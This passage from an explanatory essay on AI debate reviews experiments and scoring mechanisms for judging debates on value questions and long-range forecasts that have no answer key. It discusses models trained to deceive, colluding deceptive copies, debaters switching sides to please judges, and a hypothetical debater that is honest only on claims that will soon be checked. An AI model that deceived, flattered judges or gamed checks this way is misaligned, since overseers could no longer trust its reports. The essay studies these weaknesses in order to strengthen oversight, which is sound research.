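Debates with human judges have also had mixed results. The COVID-19 skeptics studied by Rahman and colleagues became more accurate after debates, so people can correct a mistaken starting belief. But in the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, arguments designed to exploit biases won votes for the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

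Access to both sides may not be enough if people look for confirmation of what they already think. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an AI model's answer and then researched the question online, which made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

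In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question an AI model freely and showed half of them a short AI-written argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others and 75 percent for the model alone. The arguments were not written in response to each other, so the experiment did not test a full debate.

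The researchers could detect bias in these experiments because they had the answers. On a value question, it is harder to say what counts as a bias. A councillor who gives extra weight to people alive today may be making a mistake or expressing a value. By the standard of reflective equilibrium, the extra weight is a bias if she would disown it after thinking it through. Alice can test this by raising the point and seeing whether the councillor changes her mind. If the councillor doesn't, Alice still won't know whether the extra weight reflects a real value or a persistent bias.

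### Experiments on questions with no right answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four AI models 300 subjective questions, repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

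Each model then read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, and chose a side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read that its judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. If debaters can pick their own answers, as in the original rules, both might pick the one the judge already prefers, and she would never hear the case against it.

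The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was supposed to be objective. When debaters took turns, it favored the second speaker in five of the six model pairings, by more than chance would explain. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that debaters arguing sincerely won mostly because the judge already agreed with them. Many language models probably give similar answers to dilemmas such as whether to cheat in an online exam, and the researchers did not measure the judge's own opinions. When both debaters spoke at once, the judge heard 24 versions of the debate on each question, with different debaters and with the sides swapped, and on average it chose the same answer in about 20 of them. The researchers suspect that its prior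 beliefs played a large part.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied debates without a judge. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, choosing posts on which commenters disagreed most. AI models discussed each post until they agreed, for up to four rounds.

When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most about 3 percent of debates, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 agreed much more readily. Nearly 90 percent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40 percent if GPT-4.1 did. Which model deferred to the other therefore depended heavily on the format. Newer models may behave differently,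 but a council's verdict shouldn't depend on which model speaks first.

AI systems can also change people's opinions on public issues. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved toward their opponent's view were 81 percent higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 26 to 161 percent. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

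The researchers originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. They withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected difference could be due to chance, so it remains unclear how much the personal information helped. The experiment also had no judge listening to two AI systems. In a debate, Alice could point out that Bob had tailored his case to a councillor's fears, but nobody in the experiment had that role.

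A developer who needs many verdicts on value debates may use AI judges instead of people. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 AI models with people as judges of 631 speeches on controversial topics. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. The stronger AI judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. One gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the average human rating. Five of the best AI judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, although no people scored the GPT-4.1 speeches.

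These scores measure how good a speech is. Someone can give a 5 to an excellent speech for a policy they consider unjust. So an AI judge that scores speeches as people do may still disagree with them about the policies.

### An answer key made from recorded norms

Researchers can create an answer key for some value-laden questions by writing down what a society considers acceptable. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. An AI model had to classify the characters' behavior as following local norms, breaking them or doing neither. The correct answers came from the Cultural Atlas, a guide to customs around the world.

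Two small models each answered, commented once on the other's answer, and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided. In one pairing, models that were right 63.7 and 68.9 percent of the time on their own reached 79.7 percent with this method. Debate did better than the small models alone in 20 of 21 pairings. But the larger model scored 79.2 percent by itself, and only two pairings reached that level, so the experiment gives little reason to think debate would improve on a good judge working alone.

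The models were also given the relevant norm. Without it, the small models were right only 43 to 51 percent of the time on their own, and always answering "yes" would have scored 36 percent. Much of the task was therefore applying a stated rule to a story.

A key of this kind measures whether a verdict matches the customs recorded in a guide. It cannot show whether a custom is fair, how many people in the country accept it, or whether they would keep it after reflection. Suppose a similar guide for city governments recorded that coastal cities pay for sea walls with a flat tax on every household. If Alice persuaded the council that a flat tax is unfair to the poor, the experimenters would have to count the verdict as a mistake, however good her argument was. The key can be used to test whether an AI system knows local customs, but it always favors existing practice over reform.

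### When disagreement survives reflection

Some councillors may still disagree about the wall after considering every argument. Irving and Askell suggest that research on how much weight people give to different moral considerations could help predict which of these disagreements will last. They write mainly about aligning an AI system with one person's values, because even that is hard.

When several people could judge a debate, the choice of judge can decide the result. If one councillor would favor building after reflection and another would favor waiting, the debater arguing for building should win before the first and lose before the second. Neither verdict would be an error by that judge's own standard. A developer who trains a model only on the first councillor's verdicts teaches it her values, and won't learn from the training that the second councillor would object.

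A debater could instead argue that the answer depends on which values someone holds. Alice might say that councillors who count later lives equally should build and the others should wait. She would have to defend this against Bob, much as she would have to defend a claim that nobody can tell whether to build. If she succeeded, the council would know that it had to vote on whether to count later lives equally.

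Irving and Askell want an AI system that recognizes such a disagreement to either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or return the question to people for more deliberation. They argue that delay may not be the best choice but is hopefully safe, because it leaves people where they would be without powerful AI.

Both sides of the sea wall dispute may be able to accept a compromise. If the objection to building is that poor residents need the money today, the city could borrow for 50 years, so that later residents pay much of the cost of their own protection. A debater has a reason to suggest this only if the rules let debaters propose new answers. If Alice has to defend building at today's taxpayers' expense and Bob has to defend waiting, neither gains by proposing a compromise.

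Delaying a decision is not always possible or safe. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right around an obstacle. The council has more time, but waiting is what Bob wants. If each year has a 30 percent chance of a damaging storm, as in the earlier invented example, two years of consultation before building the wall would bring a 51 percent chance of at least one such storm. The harbor district bears that risk while taxpayers elsewhere keep their money. If the council acts only when both sides agree, Bob's supporters can get what they want by refusing to agree. The council could prevent this by setting a date after which it will decide by majority vote.

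## Testing and scoring a debate when no answer will arrive

A council that votes by a deadline still has to decide how far to trust the debate it has heard. Judge accuracy and the agent score difference both require an answer key. Without one, researchers can test whether a verdict changes when they alter something irrelevant, and whether a judge's answers contradict each other. They can also score judges against other people's reports instead of the truth.

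### Changing the debate to see if the verdict changes

The table lists six tests that work without an answer key.

| What the experimenter does | Problem this can reveal | Problem it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the speaking order | The verdict depends on who speaks first | The judge favors one answer in either order |
| Has the debaters exchange answers | One debater wins through skill alone | Either debater can make the same falsehood convincing |
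| Asks for the judge's view after every statement | The judge agrees with whoever spoke last | The judge has settled on a wrong answer |
| Gives other judges more time | The judge decided too hastily | Extra thought does not correct the mistake |
| Asks logically related questions | The judge's probabilities contradict each other | The judge's false beliefs fit together |
| Changes a detail that should not matter | The judge is prejudiced about that detail | The judge is prejudiced about something else |

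Reversing the speaking order in the detective experiment showed that judges were right far more often when the honest side spoke first. Irving and colleagues suggest running each debate twice, with each debater going first once, and asking the judge who did better overall. This evens out the advantage of speaking first or last, but the judge has twice as much to read.

Alice and Bob can also swap answers. If Alice wins whether she argues for building the wall or for waiting, the council is responding to her skill. If building wins both times, skill doesn't explain the result, but the council may have favored building from the start, just as the AI judge in the experiment on moral dilemmas may have followed its prior beliefs.

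Irving and colleagues suggest testing whether a judge's view settles by asking for it after different statements. Suppose the council starts by giving a 50 percent chance to a rise of at least 20 centimeters. If its next estimates are 70, 45, 69, 46 and 70 percent, it is agreeing with whoever spoke last, and the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Estimates of 70, 56, 63, 60 and 61 percent suggest that new arguments are making less and less difference. But a council that starts at 90 percent and never moves would also pass. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and a strong bias will make a judge look very stable.

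*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes comparing judges with each other and with people who have more time to think. For example, the council might spend an hour on the debate while a few other residents spend a week on it. If the two groups often disagree, an hour is probably too short. Agreement is more informative for a value question than for a forecast, because a week of thought is at least a small step toward reflective equilibrium. The essay also warns that researchers need a source of truth to check whether such comparisons identify good judges, even if they can do without one later.

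The earlier example of a résumé with a white- or African American-sounding name is a name-swap test, which changes a detail that should not affect the answer. It is based on a study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell suggest that debate might reduce this effect, because a name-based argument against an applicant could strike at least some judges as obviously racist. But unlike the employers, the judges would know they were in an experiment and might behave better than usual.

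In the sea wall debate, researchers could give two groups of judges the same transcript with different names for the harbor district, one of which suggests an immigrant neighborhood. If 60 percent of one large group and 45 percent of the other vote to build, the name has probably changed some verdicts. This works only for details that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Changing the residents' incomes wouldn't work, because many people think a city owes more to those who can't afford to move. The test can also miss a debater's appeal to the same prejudice through something the researchers left unchanged, such as the food people eat there.

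### Looking for contradictions

If a forecaster's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Fluri and colleagues used this principle to test AI models without knowing the correct answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) developed it into ten checks. The table shows four of them applied to the council's forecasts.

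| Check | What consistency requires | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of "at least 20 centimeters" and "less than 20" add up to 100% | 55% and 60% |
| Consequence | A rise of at least 25 centimeters is no more likely than a rise of at least 20 | 40% for 25 centimeters, 35% for 20 |
| Conditional | The chance of a fast rise by 2031, times the chance of 20 centimeters by 2050 if that happens, equals the chance of both | 50% times 80%, but 60% for both |
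| Expected evidence | The forecasts after a fast and a slow rise average out to the present forecast | 80% after a fast rise, 60% after a slow one, 50% now |

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose the council pays 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the sea rises at least 20 centimeters, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.15, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps 15 cents. Their actual betting rule is more elaborate and treats the same gap as more serious when the probabilities are close to 0 or 100 percent.

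AI forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. Violations of the conditional check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The negation check is a poor guide to accuracy, since its correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because stronger models are better at both forecasting and logic.

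Removing the contradictions did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one or two of the checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but not reliably on the others. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the negation check by answering 50 percent to everything, but will fail the conditional check because 50 percent of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50. A wide range of checks is therefore harder to cheat.

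The researchers also suggest using an adversary to find the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail. In a debate, the opponent already has a reason to do this. If Alice gives an 80 percent chance to a rise of 20 centimeters and later says something that implies 50 percent, Bob can quote both statements, and the council can see that they conflict without knowing any oceanography.

Contradictions in a judge's verdicts are good evidence of a mistake, but consistency is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right. Regardless of which side spoke first, a panel of physicists in 1880 could have wrongly ruled that the luminiferous aether existed, kept that view after a month's thought, and given perfectly consistent probabilities for every related question.

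### Scoring a forecast against what happens

Forecasters usually receive a score once the outcome is known. Under a proper scoring rule, they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

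Suppose a councillor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sea will rise at least 1 centimeter by the end of 2027. If she reports 80 percent, her score will be 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.16. Exaggerating to 100 percent would worsen her expected score to 0.20, and so would hedging at 60 percent.

Nobody can measure the rise by 2050 yet, or ever measure the damage the wall prevents, so several methods use other people's reports instead of outcomes.

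### Predicting what others will predict

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Suppose two groups separately study the rise by 2050. Each member reports a number, and the score depends on how close it is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate forecasts. When people can't coordinate but expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

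Karger and colleagues tested this in 2021 by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring methods. Those scored on predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure accuracy only because the questions had answers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and may reach only one to five years ahead.

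The method rewards honesty only if forecasters expect others to reach the same conclusion. Suppose an oceanographer has found a reason to expect a rise of 17 centimeters, but she knows that the other group has read the climate agency's projection of 24. If her penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, and she expects that median to be 24, she expects to lose 49 points by reporting 17 and none by reporting 24. If she reports 24, the council won't learn what she found. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best when both groups have the same evidence, and worst when one person knows something important that the others don't.

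### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward unpopular answers. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40 percent of residents say the city should build the wall, although the average prediction was 25 percent. Everyone who said "build" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. "Wait" is the majority answer, but if 60 percent gave it and the average prediction was 75 percent, it scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

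Honest answers have a higher expected score because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose residents know that either 60 or 30 percent of the city favors building the wall, and at first think the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a resident who favors building should expect 50 percent support, and one who favors waiting only 41 percent. Each side therefore expects its own answer to be more common than the average prediction. With these figures, a supporter of the wall can expect about 0.05 points for saying "build" and −0.12 for saying "wait."

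The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs, revise them by Bayes' rule, and expect everyone else to answer honestly. It also requires a large group. Later researchers developed versions for small groups and for people with different starting beliefs.

An honest answer shows what a resident sincerely believes, which may be all the council needs on a value question. It would learn what residents think the city owes to future generations, including views they might otherwise be embarrassed to admit. On the sea-level forecast, though, it would learn only what residents expect to happen.

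### Letting the last forecaster stand in for the truth

Simply paying people to agree with each other has a basic weakness. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that it draws out only common knowledge, while people keep what they alone know to themselves. Their solution is to compare each forecaster with someone who has more information:

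1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability.
2. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5 percent, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The market pays earlier forecasters for moving the prediction closer to the last forecast.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

If a forecaster changes the prediction from *p* to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, the payment is

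*r* ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

Suppose a forecaster raises the prediction from 50 to 70 percent. The forecaster earns about 0.17 if the last forecast is 80 percent, and loses about 0.17 if the last forecast is 40 percent. If everyone agrees to repeat the starting probability, nobody earns anything.

A forecaster might still try to mislead the last one, because a more confident last forecast can mean a larger payment. The flat fee deals with this because anyone who can earn more than the fee is followed by several other forecasters, whose new information outweighs the effect of a lie.

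Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is then each forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment, and share the same starting beliefs. Different information must lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a forecaster knows. Each piece of information must be useful but not close to conclusive. The pieces must also be independent once the truth is known, a condition that fails when ten studies repeat the same measurements.

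Debate makes that last condition hard to meet. If 20 judges read the same debate and report in turn, the last judge knows little more than the first. A market of judges would work better if each had done separate research or heard a different debate.

### Using a weak AI model to compare answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied a related method, peer prediction, to AI models. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle to show why the ability to predict other people's answers is a sign of knowledge. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to predict that others will say 4.

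In the AI version, a small model estimates the probability of a second participant's answer before and after reading a first participant's answer. The first participant's score is the natural logarithm of the later probability minus that of the earlier one, so the small model never has to judge which answer is right. An answer that raises the probability from 10 to 30 percent scores ln 3, or about 1.10, and one that lowers it from 10 to 5 percent scores about −0.69.

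Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a model with only 135 million. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters rate the answers directly.

In other tests, AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. This may be because a small model cannot solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the first answer to predict the second. An honest first answer then improves its prediction more, and a deceptive one worsens it more.

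The scores were much less useful outside science and mathematics. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models start with more varied beliefs in non-scientific fields. Their basic theorem assumes shared starting beliefs, and a second theorem relaxes this only when there are many participants and many scoring models, all drawn from the same population. The method is probably least reliable on questions like what a city owes its future residents.

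### Settling a market on evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) use evidence, rather than a final opinion, to settle the question. Traders can submit a forecast, evidence or both, and the market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. In their main example, traders forecast which AI model is better at a certain task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly.

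The market then picks the winner at random, with better odds for the option that has more support. Suppose 60 of 100 pieces of evidence support one option and 40 support its rival. If the rule's "temperature" is set to 0.1, the first option has an 88 percent chance of winning. Moving one piece from the rival's side to the first option's would raise that chance only to 90 percent. Because a single piece changes the odds so little, traders gain little by hiding evidence that hurts their side. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can never gain more than a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting a belief, whatever the other traders do.

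An AI model checks each submission, and traders who think it made a mistake can stake money on a dispute. The researchers considered having traders check each other through peer prediction, but its guarantees do not hold when those checking the evidence have also bet on the result.

This suits debate in one respect, since Alice and Bob are already looking for evidence and the council can inspect what they submit. But Alice and Bob disagree about what the sea-level rise of the 1940s implies, whereas a test question clearly supports the model that answers it correctly. Ten studies based on the same measurements could also count as ten pieces of evidence unless the market's rules screen out near-duplicates. Even with good rules, the result would only show which side had more support in 2026, and the sea might still rise by a different amount.

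### When every judge believes the same falsehood

All these methods are meant to make people report what they believe or know. If a debater persuades them of something false, they will honestly report the falsehood. The table shows what happens if Alice persuades every judge of a false claim.

| Method | What replaces the outcome | Result if every judge believes Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Other people's forecasts | Every judge gets an excellent score |
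| Bayesian truth serum | How common an answer is, compared with predictions | If everyone also expected agreement, every judge scores about zero and the council gets no warning |
| Self-resolving market | The last forecast | Judges earn money for moving toward the falsehood |
| Peer prediction | How much one answer helps to predict another | Answers that repeat the falsehood help to predict each other |
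| Evidence market | The balance of the submitted evidence | The falsehood wins if the evidence for it passes the checks |

The Bayesian truth serum can help if a few judges realize that Alice's claim is false and the others don't expect anyone to. The dissenting answer is then more common than predicted, so it scores well. But a new and persuasive falsehood can score well for the same reason. If everyone expects 25 percent of judges to accept Alice's claim and her argument persuades 40 percent, the claim scores 0.47, the same as a true answer with those percentages.

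AI judges with similar training data can also share a false belief before the debate starts. A debater trained to win their votes would have good reason to build on that belief instead of correcting it.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used four copies of one model and told some of them to deceive. With a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones when at least half the copies were deceptive. A much smaller scoring model still favored honest answers when half were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three of the four were. The theorems do not cover participants who collude.

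### Diverse models and occasional checks

One remedy is to use more varied participants. Qiu and colleagues ran a further test with six participants from three model families. Half of the participants were deceptive, and small scoring models still resisted deception better than large ones. The researchers also suggest adding people to the group to represent human preferences and make collusion harder.

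*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how unlikely each word of one model's answer was according to a second model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did, scoring 0.73 against 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could expose errors that the first model had made with confidence. On this test, the second model did not have to be more capable than the first, so a difference in how companies build their models may be enough.

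Disagreement between models is a useful reason to look more closely, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the models may share an error. Using different models helps only if at least one of them lacks that error, and nobody can confirm this without knowing what the error is.

Researchers can also check a small number of answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several scoring models on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. The council could do the same with judges by including short-term forecasts among the long-term ones. A judge that gets 35 of 50 such questions right scores 70 percent, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers will be able to test whether consistency still correlates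 with accuracy over several years.

Some answers are expensive but possible to check, such as whether the flood study of the other harbor used sound methods. The council could pay for an independent review of one claim in 20, chosen at random after the debate, and multiply the reward or penalty by 20. Debaters who care about their average reward would then have the same incentive as if the council reviewed every claim.

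This works only if debaters can't tell in advance which claims the council might review. Choosing claims at random prevents this for claims about studies and costs, but debaters can tell from a forecast's date whether the council will be able to check it soon. An AI debater could learn to be careful about the sea level in 2027, which the council will soon check, but make whatever forecast for 2050 would win the debate.
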